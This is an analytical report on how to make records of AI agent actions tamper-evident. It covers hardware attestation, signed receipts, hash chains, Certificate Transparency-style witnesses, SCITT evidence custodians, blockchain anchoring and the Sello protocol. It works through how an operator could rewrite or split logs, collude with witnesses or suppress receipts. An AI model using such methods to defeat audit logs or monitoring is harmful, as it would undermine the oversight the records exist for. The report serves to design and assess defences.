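TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) applies this approach to AI agents. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it would govern the specification, which came from OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute helped develop it. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), a TRACE record links the environment, the software that ran, the policies, the classification of the data and the tools the agent used. TRACE relies on AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud company hosting it can't read that memory. The TRACE project page (2026) describes version 0.1 as a developer preview that may change. Developers downloaded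 the reference library nearly 135,000 times in its first ten weeks, but that figure doesn't measure how many firms use the records.

OPAQUE correctly argues that a written policy or a sandbox configuration doesn't prove which controls were in force while an agent ran. Attestation is better evidence. Suppose an outside group published the auditor's code, and the chip keeps the auditor's key where the operator can't reach it. If the hardware works, the operator can't sign false records in the auditor's name or alter an entry before the auditor signs it. The supplier then wouldn't need to worry about who holds the signing key, and would worry less about who administers the machine.

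The operator can still control when the auditor runs by switching the machine off or disconnecting it for an hour, and can send some payments by another route. Encrypted memory protects a customer from the cloud company, but in a dispute about an agent the suspect is often the customer, who chose the software and supplies its inputs. A matching hash shows only that the machine loaded the expected code, so the supplier also has to know what that code does, including whether it lets the operator log in and change settings.

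Attestation doesn't make the input true, either. If the harness sends the auditor a false statement that a manager approved the payment, well-written code on secure hardware will still sign it. A record can show that a known program, under a known policy, signed an account of certain actions, but the account may be incomplete or rest on false inputs. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, as saying that with general adoption of TRACE, people could "prove what [agents] actually did", which is too strong a claim.

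An attestation report from Monday morning doesn't rule out an intruder tampering with the auditor that afternoon. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* describes attestation at startup as well established, while continuous attestation during operation "remains largely undefined".

Finally, the supplier has to trust the chip maker, which vouches for the key that signs the evidence. That trust may be reasonable, because AMD has no obvious interest in whether one invoice was paid. But if the firm runs the gateway, the monitor and the auditor on the same kind of chip, a flaw in that chip could undermine all three.

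### Three confirmations from one operator

The value of the three confirmations depends on how their errors are related. Suppose each process always confirms a payment that happened, and falsely confirms one time in ten a payment that didn't. A confirmation is then ten times as likely if the payment happened, so it multiplies the odds of payment by 10. If the three processes err independently, all three falsely confirm a missing payment one time in 1,000, and together they multiply the odds by 1,000. A supplier who initially saw a 20 percent chance of payment, or odds of 1 to 4, would end up at odds of 250 to 1, or a probability of 99.6 percent.

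If all three processes read the same output from the harness, they are all wrong whenever the harness is wrong, which still happens one time in ten. The three confirmations then multiply the odds by 10, just as one would, and the supplier's confidence that the payment happened rises to about 71 percent. If the operator would make all three confirm the payment whether or not it happened, the factor is 1, and the supplier's confidence should stay at 20 percent. The receipts could look identical in all three cases, with three names and three valid signatures from three keys.

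The supplier usually doesn't know which case applies, but even a small chance of faking greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose the processes err independently except for a 1 percent chance that the operator would fake all three confirmations of a missing payment. The chance of three false confirmations is then about 1.1 percent, nearly all of it from the operator, and the factor falls from 1,000 to about 91. Adding more processes can't raise it above 100, so the supplier would gain more from evidence about who controls the existing ones.

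*The Sybil Attack* (John Douceur, 2002) describes a related problem in peer-to-peer networks that protect data by spreading copies or tasks among several participants. This offers no protection if the participants are really one party using several identities. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such an attack is always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination. Requiring each identity to solve a resource-intensive puzzle only limits how many identities an attacker can create, and it fails if the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones also fails once the attacker controls enough of them. By the same reasoning, the supplier learns nothing from the gateway's statement that the auditor is independent.

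Toraman's draft suggests how a verifier could report what it knows about control. If someone signs a statement about an outcome, the verifier compares that signer with the party that requested the action and, separately, with the party that approved it. For each comparison, it reports one of five findings: one key signed both, different keys belong to one administrator, the signers have separate roles in one organization, they belong to independent organizations, or the relationship is unknown. The verifier must base each finding on its own information, and the default is "unknown". It must also compare the keys themselves, since an operator can register one key under two names. In the supplier's case, the correct finding would be that different keys belong to one administrator.

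This part of Toraman's draft is also advice, and Toraman says that no existing implementation can establish that two organizations are independent. The software rightly omits this finding instead of guessing, but the supplier will have to investigate the organizations' independence by other means.

Farley treats an outside authority's claim as independent corroboration only if the authority signed it, the signature verifies, and the reader obtained the authority's key from outside the receipt. The reader must also have grounds to believe that the receipt's signer does not control that key. Without this last condition, a firm could sign the claim with a second key of its own and pass every other test. Farley calls a difference between the two keys "necessary but not sufficient".

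Even a claim that meets all these conditions may not concern the action in the receipt. In Farley's format, the authority signs only its own claim, and its signature does not cover the tool, the session or the decision. A firm could obtain one genuine statement that a supplier's details are in order and attach it to a hundred payments. The reader has to judge from the statement's subject and date whether it applies to a particular payment.

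The test of the faulty receipts shows how easily one omission can look like wide agreement, even when nobody lies. Toraman's five verification programs are each in a different programming language, but the Go, Rust and C# versions are ports of the Python one, which its developers wrote against the TypeScript original. All five lacked the same checks, so all five accepted the transfer that was both simulated and real. A buyer who ran all five and saw five valid results would have learned little more than from running one.

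### Where the signer runs

Where the signer runs determines who could forge its receipts. The paper *Notarized Agents* describes three modes of Pipelock, a security tool for agents. The signer can run inside the agent's process, in a separate program that the operator runs, or with a third party.

A signer inside the agent's process is the easiest to install. Farley lists plug-ins of this kind for several popular agent frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex. They sign each tool call as the framework handles it. But the agent's process can then usually access the signing key. If an attacker tricks the agent into running malicious code in that process, the code may be able to read the key and sign anything with it. Calls that don't trigger the plug-in also get no receipt.

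A separate program can keep the key away from the agent. It may be a sidecar, a small program that runs beside the agent, or a gateway that many agents share. ScopeBlind's main product, for example, sits between an agent and its tools and signs a receipt for each decision. A manipulated agent can't easily forge these receipts, which is an improvement if the firm is mainly worried about its own agent. But the supplier is worried about the firm, which still has the key. The gateway is also an enforcement point, so its receipts about its own checks are self-reports.

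If a third party runs the signer, the operator can't produce receipts in the third party's name. This is the most useful of the three positions for a supplier. But the third party sees only the calls that the operator sends through it, and the operator may be its paying customer. It also knows only that a request went out, whereas a receipt signed by the bank could show what the bank did with the request.

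A receipt doesn't show where its signer runs. Farley's format has no field for this, and it produces the same kind of record from a plug-in as from a gateway. Adding a field wouldn't prove the location, because the signer would fill it in. To find out, the supplier would have to look at the contract with the third party or ask that party directly for its key.

### What a narrow receipt is good for

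Toraman responds to all these limitations by arguing that a receipt should be narrow. In Toraman's view, a record presented as proving more than it can is worse than no record, because readers can't tell what it does prove. This is too harsh on existing logs, many of which are useful despite being presented this way. But it is a good reason to state a receipt's limits in the specification, where a buyer can find them before a dispute.

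Receipts can expose changes by anyone who lacks the signing key, such as an employee who manages the firm's storage. Some outside evidence for this comes from July 2026, when an independent program examined 23 test files that Toraman had published as examples of manipulated records and found at least one integrity problem in every file. One file contained two chains of genuine receipts that had been spliced together. Because the files were prepared examples, the result doesn't show how well receipts resist a determined insider who has the key.

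Signed receipts also commit the firm to one version of events. If the supplier receives a receipt on Friday that marks the payment as EXECUTED, the firm can't plausibly claim on Monday that its gateway blocked the payment. The supplier doesn't need an independent observer here, because it is using the firm's own statement against the firm. The receipt is much less useful to the firm as proof that it paid.

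A third use is to connect records from different parties. A companion draft by Toraman defines a fingerprint for an approval and the exact attempt to carry it out. If the firm and an outside party both record this fingerprint, a verifier can tell that their records concern the same action. Another companion draft covers payments on public ledgers, where the verifier can compare the firm's claim with a record that the firm doesn't keep. A matching fingerprint shows which of several €4,200 payments a ledger entry refers to, but it doesn't prove that anyone approved the payment or that it succeeded.

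All of these uses require the supplier to have the receipt. Farley warns that an operator can remove the most recent receipts from a chain, and every remaining link and signature will still verify. To notice the removal, the supplier needs a signed checkpoint stored where the operator can't later rewrite it.

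## Logs their operator can rewrite, and the witnesses that detect it

A firm that holds both the log file and the signing key can remove an entry from the middle of the log as well as drop the latest receipts. Suppose the agent that pays invoices wrote four entries in the firm's log one afternoon, and the firm later wants to hide the third.

| | Original log | Rewritten log |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | Agent reads the invoice; hash A | Unchanged; hash A |
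| Entry 2 | Agent pays €4,200; hash B | Unchanged; hash B |
| Entry 3 | Agent pays €900 to an unapproved payee; hash C | Agent ends the session; hash E |
| Entry 4 | Agent ends the session; hash D | None |

After the firm deletes the €900 payment, the entry that ended the session still contains hash C, which no longer matches anything. The firm replaces hash C with hash B, renumbers the entry from 4 to 3, recomputes the entry's hash and signs the entry again. A verifier who receives the new file will find that every hash matches, every signature is valid and the numbers run from 1 to 3 without a gap.

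Rewriting a longer log isn't much harder. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built takes about 48 microseconds per entry, so a firm could rewrite 100,000 entries in roughly five seconds. In the documentation of *hark*, a small tool for recording agent runs, DevGurav (2026) writes that a hash chain signed by its operator "proves nothing against the operator". That is right as long as nobody else has a copy of the log or a checkpoint.

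### What a stored checkpoint catches

Suppose the supplier's auditor stored a checkpoint when the session ended, recording four entries and the hash D. The rewritten log has only three entries. The firm could add a harmless fourth entry to restore the count, but the hash would no longer be D, and finding an entry that produces D would require breaking the hash function. Months later, when the log has grown to 500 entries, the auditor can still recompute the hash at entry 4 and compare it with D. A mismatch proves that the history changed, but the auditor needs a copy of the old entries to find out what the firm removed.

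Tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues show how much detection depends on the outside copy. With a hash chain alone, their verifier caught crude edits and deletions, which left later entries unchanged, at nine of ten positions. It missed those at the last position because no later entry could reveal the change. When the researchers instead recorded a complete alternative history, the chain exposed none of the ten forgeries, because each was consistent with itself. Comparing them with fingerprints stored on a blockchain exposed all ten.

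A checkpoint cannot reveal a deletion that the firm made before the checkpoint was taken. If the firm removes the €900 payment at 14:10 and the auditor takes the first checkpoint at 14:15, the checkpoint will match the rewritten log. More frequent checkpoints give the firm less time to delete entries undetected. But the firm may also send its checkpoints late, so someone outside the firm has to notice when one is overdue.

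A checkpoint also cannot reveal an event that the harness never recorded, because intact records can still be incomplete. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a preprint about a tool that seals records of agent runs, reports that verification rejected all three kinds of tampering tested. The tool also recorded all expected model calls and calls through MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. But its records covered only about 65 percent of the evidence that the ten test scenarios called for, because it doesn't yet capture some types of event.

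### How Certificate Transparency handles rewritten histories

Certificate Transparency, the public log system for web certificates, has the same problem on a much larger scale. Browsers use these certificates to check that they have reached the right website. A certificate authority that makes a mistake or has been hacked may issue a certificate for a bank's domain to a stranger. If every certificate must appear in a public log, the bank can search for certificates it never requested. This works only if log operators can't hide entries, so the system has to assume an operator might try.

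Each log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. The operator hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single root hash remains. It then signs the root together with the number of entries to produce a checkpoint called a signed tree head (STH).

An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the tree. To prove that a four-entry log contains entry 3, the operator supplies the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The reader hashes entry 3, combines the result with the other two values and checks that this gives the signed root. The proof requires three hashes for a log with eight entries and about 20 for one with a million. The reader doesn't need to see the other entries, which would be useful for an agent log that records confidential payments.

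A consistency proof shows that a newer tree extends an older one. Suppose a log grows from four entries to eight. The old root is then the hash of the new tree's left half, so the operator only has to supply the hash of the right half. The reader combines it with the stored old root and should get the new root. If the operator had deleted entry 3, the new tree would no longer contain the old root, and the operator couldn't produce a valid proof.

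These proofs do not rule out a split view, in which the operator maintains two trees. The operator could show the bank a tree with the €900 payment and the auditor a tree without it, and give each of them valid proofs for years. The bank and the auditor have to compare the signed roots they received to discover this. Two different roots for the same number of entries, or two roots that no consistency proof can connect, are evidence against the operator because it signed both.

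Google does much of this comparison for Chrome. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a monitor that checks the logs' availability, contents and consistency, partly in near real time. Chrome's security engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours.

One log lost its place in Chrome after such a failure. Izenpe, a Basque certificate authority, had used the same signing key for its production log and a test log. Ayer (2016), in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*, pointed out that the shared key made it possible to obtain two validly signed checkpoints that no consistency proof could connect. He argued that Chrome shouldn't accept the explanation that one of them came from a different log, because any operator caught with two histories could give the same excuse. Sleevi (2016), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, announced that Izenpe's log had shown two conflicting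 trees and that Chrome would stop accepting its receipts on 30 May 2016, including those already issued. The cause was careless key management, but Chrome removed the log because outsiders could no longer tell an accident from fraud. The next year, Ayer (2017), in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, published conflicting checkpoints from another company's log.

A consistency proof protects only the data that the operator puts into the tree. In 2025, new logs at Cloudflare stored some certificates without the full chain of certificates that vouched for them. In *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, Valenta (2025) thanked Ayer for his vigilance and explained that Cloudflare could repair the stored entries because the tree does not authenticate that field. Cloudflare announced its plan, but it could have changed the field secretly without making any proof fail. An auditor of an agent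 log should ask which fields the hash covers, because the firm can replace the approver's name at any time if the hash leaves it out.

### Counting operators instead of logs

Chrome also limits its dependence on any one log operator. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate valid for up to 180 days must normally contain signed receipts from two different logs, and a longer-lived one needs three. At least two of the receipts must come from different log operators. Google previously required a receipt from one of its own logs. O'Brien (2022), in *Chrome CT Policy Update*, announced that certificates issued from 15 April 2022 would instead need receipts from two distinct operators.

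If a log changes operators, Chrome attributes each receipt to whoever operated the log when it issued the receipt. This is a good rule for AI logs too. A verifier should count the parties that controlled the signing keys at the time of signing, regardless of how many logs or witnesses they named, so two services with the same parent company count once.

Google's method of establishing that two operators are distinct is weaker. It treats them as distinct if they have separate entries in its list. Under Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, a new applicant asserts that it is organizationally independent of every listed operator, and it must report any change that affects this. Google tests whether logs are append-only and consistent, but the policy describes no test of who owns an operator. Google can remove a log at any time and for any reason, which gives operators an incentive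 to be honest. A firm that chooses a witness for its own agent has no comparable authority over that witness, and fewer outsiders would notice a false declaration.

A list can also become meaningless while the check that uses it keeps running. In 2026 Google warned about apps that rely on frozen copies of its log list. Those copies contain two "mimic" logs whose keys anyone can get, so any certificate can pass the check with two receipts without appearing in a real log.

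### How many witnesses a log needs

Comparing views may come too late, because a reader could act on a false history before meeting anyone who has seen the other version. In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2016), Syta and colleagues proposed that readers accept a statement only after a group of outside witnesses has also signed it.

Each witness stores the last checkpoint it signed. When the operator presents a new one, the witness cosigns it only if a consistency proof shows that it extends the old one. The witness doesn't have to read the entries. Readers accept a checkpoint if it has a minimum number of cosignatures, called the quorum. A timestamping service can't do this job alone because it signs a hash and a time without checking whether the hash is consistent with an earlier one, so it would stamp both versions of a split view.

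How large the quorum must be depends on how many witnesses the log operator controls. Let n be the number of witnesses, k the quorum and m the number under the operator's control. The operator wants two conflicting histories to reach the quorum. Its own m witnesses sign both, while each honest witness signs only one. If a honest witnesses sign one history and b sign the other, the operator needs:

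a + m ≥ k and b + m ≥ k

Adding these gives a + b + 2m ≥ 2k. There are only n − m honest witnesses, so a + b can't exceed n − m. The attack is therefore possible only if n + m ≥ 2k, which means:

k ≤ (n + m)/2

The operator needs to control at least 2k − n witnesses, or none if that number is zero or less. It can then succeed by showing each history to about half of the honest witnesses.

| Quorum, out of five witnesses | Controlled witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
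|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

With five witnesses and a quorum of three, an operator that controls one witness can get signatures for two conflicting histories. It shows one history to two of the other witnesses and the second history to the remaining two, and the witness it controls signs both, so each history gets three signatures. With a quorum of four, even controlling two witnesses isn't enough. If the three honest witnesses split two to one, one history gets four signatures and the other gets three. A quorum of five protects best against a split view, but a single witness that fails or refuses to sign can then block every new checkpoint. A quorum of four seems a reasonable compromise.

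Adding witnesses without raising the quorum makes a split view easier. If the group grows from five to seven and the quorum stays at four, the operator needs to control only one witness instead of three. To judge a vendor's protection against split views, a customer therefore needs to know the quorum and who controls each witness, as well as the number of witnesses.

The value of m depends on who controls the witnesses, which a list of names and keys doesn't show. Suppose three of the five witnesses have different names but belong to one hosting company that is willing to help the firm. Then m is 3, and a quorum of four fails. An honest witness can also count toward m by accident. If its administrator restores it from an old backup, it may lose its record of a checkpoint it has signed and then sign a conflicting one.

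Even five honest witnesses can't recover an entry that the firm deleted before the first checkpoint. They would correctly cosign the rewritten log, because it extends everything they have seen.

### SCITT and the "independent Evidence Custodian"

In June 2026, the IETF published a general standard for logs of this kind as RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). It defines SCITT, the architecture on which Toraman's receipts build. Unlike the agent drafts that build on it, RFC 9943 is a Proposed Standard with the consensus of the IETF community. Its examples come from software supply chains, but issuers can register other kinds of statements too.

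In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service verifies the signature, checks the statement against its own admission policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. It must register the admission policy in the log so that an auditor can repeat the checks. Receipts must support inclusion proofs, but support for consistency proofs is optional. A supplier with two receipts may therefore need access to the whole log to check whether both belong to the same log history.

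Birkholz and colleagues say that registration proves only that the issuer made a statement, and that issuers may register some statements and withhold others. They advise readers to accept a statement only if they can find a receipt for it from a service they trust. This prevents a firm from relying on an unregistered record, but it doesn't help with the €900 payment, because the firm doesn't want to present any record of it.

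The standard also permits one kind of rewriting. If a thief obtains a service's signing key, the service can roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts with a new key. This may be the best way to recover from a real theft, but a dishonest operator could falsely claim a theft to remove inconvenient entries. A reader who kept an old receipt would still have evidence, although the operator could dismiss it as the thief's work. Ayer's objection to Izenpe's explanation seems just as strong here.

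*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts the SCITT architecture to AI agents. It is an individual Internet-Draft that dates from April and expires on 15 October 2026. The company that operates the agent is the issuer. It signs a record of each consequential action, such as a payment, trade or credit decision, and submits it to an "Evidence Custodian", which runs the transparency service, keeps the chain and returns a signed receipt.

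Emirdag defines the custodian as an independent party that is not the agent's operator and has no financial or operational interest in the agent's behavior. The draft treats this independence as a trust assumption. If the operator and custodian are the same entity, Emirdag writes, "the tamper-evidence guarantees are void". But the draft provides no way to test this assumption. Before admitting a record, the custodian must check its format, the issuer's key, the times and the chain. For some actions, it must also check that the issuer has redacted at least one field. None of these checks covers who owns or pays the custodian. The receipt identifies the custodian, but the custodian fills in that field itself.

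A verifier can complete Emirdag's four checks without the custodian. They cover the hash of the record's contents, the link to the previous record, the issuer's signature and the sequence number. The verifier needs the record, the issuer's public key and either the previous hash or a receipt. If the firm provides the previous hash, a log it has rewritten can pass all four checks and be marked "VERIFIED". The supplier should therefore insist on the custodian's receipts and get the custodian's key from someone other than the firm.

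Emirdag (2026), in the companion document *Evidence Envelope Specification v0.1*, interprets an unbroken sequence of numbers as "no omissions". This is too strong, because an action that the firm never records gets no number and so leaves no gap. This holds under both of the draft's options, whether the firm numbers the records before submitting them or the custodian numbers them on arrival. The firm also assigns an identifier to each agent, and each identifier has its own chain, so the firm could run a second agent and never start a chain for it.

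The timing rule has a similar weakness. The custodian must reject a record submitted more than 300 seconds after its capture. But the firm's software writes the capture time, and the draft sets no limit on the delay between the action and its capture. A firm could hold a record back for a week, edit it and submit it with a new capture time. An attentive auditor would notice the week's delay, unless the firm also changed the recorded time of the action.

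By this report's definition, the custodian can be an independent observer of the firm's submissions but not of the payments, since everything it knows about the payments comes from the firm. Its receipts can show when each record arrived and where it stood in the chain, and together they commit the firm to one version from then on. This is valuable, but narrower than the phrase "independently verifiable" in the draft's abstract suggests.

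The custodian itself could also present a split view, showing different readers different versions of a chain. Emirdag writes that SCITT guarantees this can't happen. Birkholz and colleagues make a weaker claim. They require services to keep a single history, but expect that some will be compromised and offer proofs that let honest parties catch them. A custodian that holds its own key can sign two chains, as the Izenpe case shows. Emirdag acknowledges that an issuer and a custodian who collude can fabricate or suppress evidence undetected by readers who rely on that custodian alone, and calls this "the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system".

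More parties would help, and SCITT allows an issuer to register the same statement with several services, but Emirdag's draft doesn't require this or provide for witnesses. Comparing views is also harder for agent logs than for certificates, which anyone can look up. Emirdag wants to restrict access to the chains, since even the times and sequence numbers reveal how busy an agent is. The custodian could still send its checkpoints to witnesses, who need only a count, a hash and a proof. They would learn how many actions the agent had taken but not what the actions were.

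Emirdag works for VERIDIC, which publishes the companion specification under an open license but keeps its own custody infrastructure proprietary. The company stands to gain if firms come to need evidence custodians. The case for outside custody doesn't depend on VERIDIC, but the draft lacks a test of independence, and VERIDIC's commercial interest is a reason to want one.

### Blockchain anchors and hosted witnesses

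A public blockchain can replace a chosen group of witnesses, because many computers with different owners keep the same sequence of records. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder publishes one fingerprint per batch of log entries to a blockchain, a step they call anchoring. They favor anchoring over timestamping services and transparency logs based on an analysis of trust assumptions, but they did not build or test either alternative.

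The cost of anchoring depends mainly on the network. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the computation on a test network but assumed the prices. Smaller batches leave less time for an undetected deletion. If an agent produces one event per second, batches of 1,000 leave about 17 minutes, while batches of ten leave ten seconds and cost about $23 for the same 100,000 events on the cheaper network. At these prices, cost is a weak reason for infrequent checkpoints. However, many of the cheaper networks depend on a single operator to order transactions, so an anchor may arrive late if that operator fails.

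Anchoring prevents a split view only if all readers check the same blockchain contract. The firm announces which contract and account belong to its recorder. If that account publishes two fingerprints for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. But the firm could create two contracts and give one address to the supplier and the other to the auditor. The supplier and auditor would discover this only by comparing addresses, just as readers of a transparency log have to compare roots.

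Most agent logs have no such protection yet. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven tracing tools in June 2026 and found none that made stored traces tamper-evident. A few small projects are trying to add this protection. *hark*, which is at version 0.1, can register a run in the public log of Sigstore, a system for software signatures. Its verification command reports on a separate line whether the run was registered, and for an unregistered run it prints "integrity only, no non-equivocation". Other tools would do well to copy this, since a single "valid" result doesn't distinguish registered runs from unregistered ones. Even with registration, the operator can still run the agent several times, discard the unfavorable runs and register only the one it prefers.

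Kuan plans a paid witness service for halo-record, but it has no track record yet of catching rewritten logs. Help Net Security quotes him as saying that most current users are engineers and security researchers trying the package out. A customer who relied on the service alone would have one witness and a quorum of one. By the formula above, a firm would need to control only that witness to show two histories.

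## Receipts signed by the service that receives the call

Witnesses can catch a firm that rewrites its log, but every entry in the log still comes from the firm's own software. Juan Figuera's preprint *Notarized Agents* (June 2026) proposes a protocol, Sello, in which the services an agent calls write the record instead. When the agent asks a bank to make a payment, for example, the bank signs a receipt for the request with its own key.

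Having the receiving service sign puts the signer outside both the operator's systems and any gateway that the operator runs. Figuera compared Sello with seven other receipt systems, including Farley's format and Pipelock, and found that none of the seven has the receiving service sign. Signet, one of the seven, comes fairly close, because it can have a server co-sign its responses "when you control both sides", according to Glama, a directory of tools for agents. But the second signature adds little if the operator controls both sides.

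Sello distinguishes the agent's owner, who deploys it and reads the receipts, from the operator, who runs it. If the firm hires a contractor to run its invoice agent, the firm is the owner and the contractor is the operator. Figuera assumes an adversary who controls the agent, the operator's infrastructure and the network path. He also assumes that the services' signing keys are safe and that at least one service the agent calls is honest.

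### One payment, step by step

The agent carries an authorization token, a signed statement that it may call certain services. Sello adds the firm's public encryption key to this token, and only the firm has the matching private key.

When the agent asks the bank to pay €4,200, it presents the token. The bank verifies the token issuer's signature and reads the firm's encryption key from the token. Because the signature covers that key, the contractor can't replace it. The bank then makes the payment or refuses it under its own rules. In either case, it writes a receipt that records the type of action, the time, and hashes of the request and the response. It encrypts the receipt with the firm's key, signs the encrypted package and submits it to a transparency log. The log returns an inclusion proof, and outside witnesses cosign the log's checkpoints.

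The package has a short unencrypted header containing a hash of the token and identifiers for the signing key and the log. To reconstruct what the agent did, the firm hashes its own copy of the token and asks each log it trusts for matching entries. It checks that each entry identifies the log that returned it and verifies the inclusion proof against the cosigned root. It then looks up the bank's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the receipt. The receipt is valid only if every step succeeds.

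The contractor can't forge or edit this receipt, but if it controls the token issuer, it may be able to interfere before the receipt is signed. It could put its own encryption key in the token, so that the firm couldn't read the receipts. It could also issue a second token that the firm doesn't know about, and the firm would never search for the receipts linked to it. The firm should control the issuer or use one that the contractor doesn't control.

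The firm also needs the original request to confirm the amount, since the receipt contains only a hash of the request. If the contractor has the only other copy, the firm may have to ask the bank for its copy.

Sello protects an owner from an operator. It does much less for a supplier in a dispute with the owner, because the supplier can't read the receipts without the owner's help. Figuera suggests that services could also encrypt receipts to a regulator, who could then read them without the owner's cooperation, but he hasn't built this.

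### Whose clock to trust

Suppose a thief steals the bank's signing key on 10 June and the bank revokes it on 12 June. On 15 June the thief signs a receipt for a payment that never happened and dates it 3 June. A verifier can't rely on the date in the receipt to tell when it was signed, because the signer chooses that date.

Sello therefore relies on the time when the log added the entry. If a key has been revoked, the firm rejects any receipt signed with it that the log added at or after the revocation. The thief's receipt fails this test, while the bank's real receipts from May remain valid. Receipts that the thief forged and submitted between 10 and 12 June still pass, as Figuera acknowledges. The firm may also use a stored copy of the registry for up to 24 hours, so it could learn of the revocation a day late.

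Figuera argues that a compromised service can't backdate the log's entry. That is true if the log's operator is honest, but the operator may be able to change the time. The reference software for Sello can search Rekor, Sigstore's public log. According to Sigstore's *Timestamps*, the first version of Rekor takes the time from its internal clock and stores it outside the append-only structure, so someone could alter it without detection. The second version leaves timestamps to a separate authority. But Sigstore announced in *rekor evolution* that its public service would keep the first version as the default for the foreseeable future.

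Witnesses could date receipts more reliably than the log does. Under *tlog cosignature*, a specification for witnesses, each cosignature includes the time it was made. If a witness cosigned a checkpoint on 4 June that covers the bank's receipt, the receipt existed by then, whatever time the log reports. The bank could also attach a timestamp from an outside authority. *RFC 9921*, by Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert, defines a standard way to do this for the signature format Sello uses. Either method would prevent the log operator, acting alone, from backdating a forged receipt to before the revocation.

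### Verifying one receipt and finding them all

An inclusion proof covers a single receipt, so it doesn't show that the log returned every receipt that matched the firm's search. If twenty receipts match and the log's operator returns ten, all ten will pass every check. The log's search index might also omit some entries, or the firm might forget to search one of the logs.

Figuera treats this as a separate problem from cryptographic security and describes three remedies. The log's operator could sign a statement that its list of results is complete up to a certain entry. The firm could download the whole log and search it directly, which takes a lot of resources but prevents the operator from filtering the results. Or services could submit each receipt to several logs, so that hiding a receipt would require all of their operators to collude. The current version of Sello includes none of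 the three.

The signed statement is the weakest of the three because a dishonest operator can sign a false one, and the firm would need a copy of a missing receipt to expose it. pkg.go.dev's *Verifiable Index* describes a stronger alternative, a search index in which readers can verify each result and how the operator built the index. Using several logs seems practical, but the bank would have to encrypt and sign a separate copy for each log because each Sello package names a single log in its signed header.

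Rekor is currently a poor fit for these searches. Figuera notes that its first version doesn't index the field that contains the token's hash. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the second version has no search index, though the project plans a separate service with a verifiable index. The second version also no longer accepts entries in Sello's signature format.

### Calls that leave no receipt

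If the agent calls only services that don't participate in Sello, the log stays empty, and the firm can't tell whether the agent did anything. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and considers it the protocol's most fundamental limitation.

In reply, Figuera proposes heartbeats. The token would name certain services that must issue a receipt every few seconds, whether or not the agent calls them. A gap would then be evidence that someone was blocking receipts. Figuera hasn't implemented heartbeats, and he concedes that an operator could drop them too. As a partial fix, he suggests sending some directly to the owner. Even perfect heartbeats would show only that the named services' receipts were getting through, so they wouldn't reveal a payment through a second bank that doesn't use Sello.

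Receipts alone can't establish that the agent made no forbidden payment, because the coverage result that Zhao and colleagues proved for the email claim also applies here. A single receipt could, however, show that the agent made one.

The firm can reduce the problem by limiting what the agent can use. If all the firm's money is in accounts at participating banks, the contractor can't spend it without calling one of them. Data are harder to protect, because the agent can send a copy of a document to almost any website, and the contractor controls the network.

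The firm must also decide how to treat a missing receipt. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026), a preprint, reports tests of a similar design, in which the receiving organization signs a receipt for each message it admits. In 1,600 checks on synthetic workflows with missing or faulty evidence, the verification program accepted the evidence 100 times, always with a receipt missing and in a mode that made receipts optional. When receipts are optional, a cheat is therefore better off withholding a receipt than forging one. The firm can require receipts from its bank but not from services that don't issue them.

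### Services that belong to the operator

A contractor that owns one of the called services also has that service's signing key, so it can issue receipts for events that never happened, and those receipts will pass every check. An independent service might also agree to sign false receipts for the contractor.

Figuera replies that a real action often involves several services. If an agent books a hotel room and pays by card, both the hotel and the card company should issue receipts, so a hotel receipt without a matching card receipt is suspicious. He presents this as an additional safeguard but doesn't formalize it. It can't help with an action that involves only one service, such as looking up a supplier's address, and a colluding service could invent actions of this kind. The safeguard also fails if one company owns both services. Sello's registry wouldn't show the common owner, since it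 lists only each service's identifier and keys.

A dishonest service can also make one event look like two by encrypting and signing its record again. Sello instructs owners to merge receipts that match in service, token, action, hashes and time (to the second). But the service writes the time, so it can avoid a match by changing the time.

A receipt from an honest and independent bank is good evidence that the agent requested a payment. But the receipt is only the bank's self-report of how it carried out the payment, like a gateway's log of its own checks.

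### Why a service would sign

Figuera says that no services had adopted Sello in 2026 and that services currently have no reason to. The computation required is probably not the obstacle. On a laptop with an Apple M2 processor, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28. An owner could verify 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. These tests used a simulated log in the same process, so the times exclude reaching a real one.

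To avoid that delay, Figuera recommends that services respond to the agent first and submit the receipt in the background. This is a sensible way to save time, but a service that crashes before submitting the receipt may leave an action without one.

The software is also at an early stage. According to the project documentation reproduced in Pkg Stats' *sello*, a developer can add receipts to a tool with a few lines of code, but checking proofs from the live Rekor log and managing service identities in production are still future work. According to PyPI's *Sello Python SDK*, the Python version mainly covers issuing receipts, so owners need other tools to read them.

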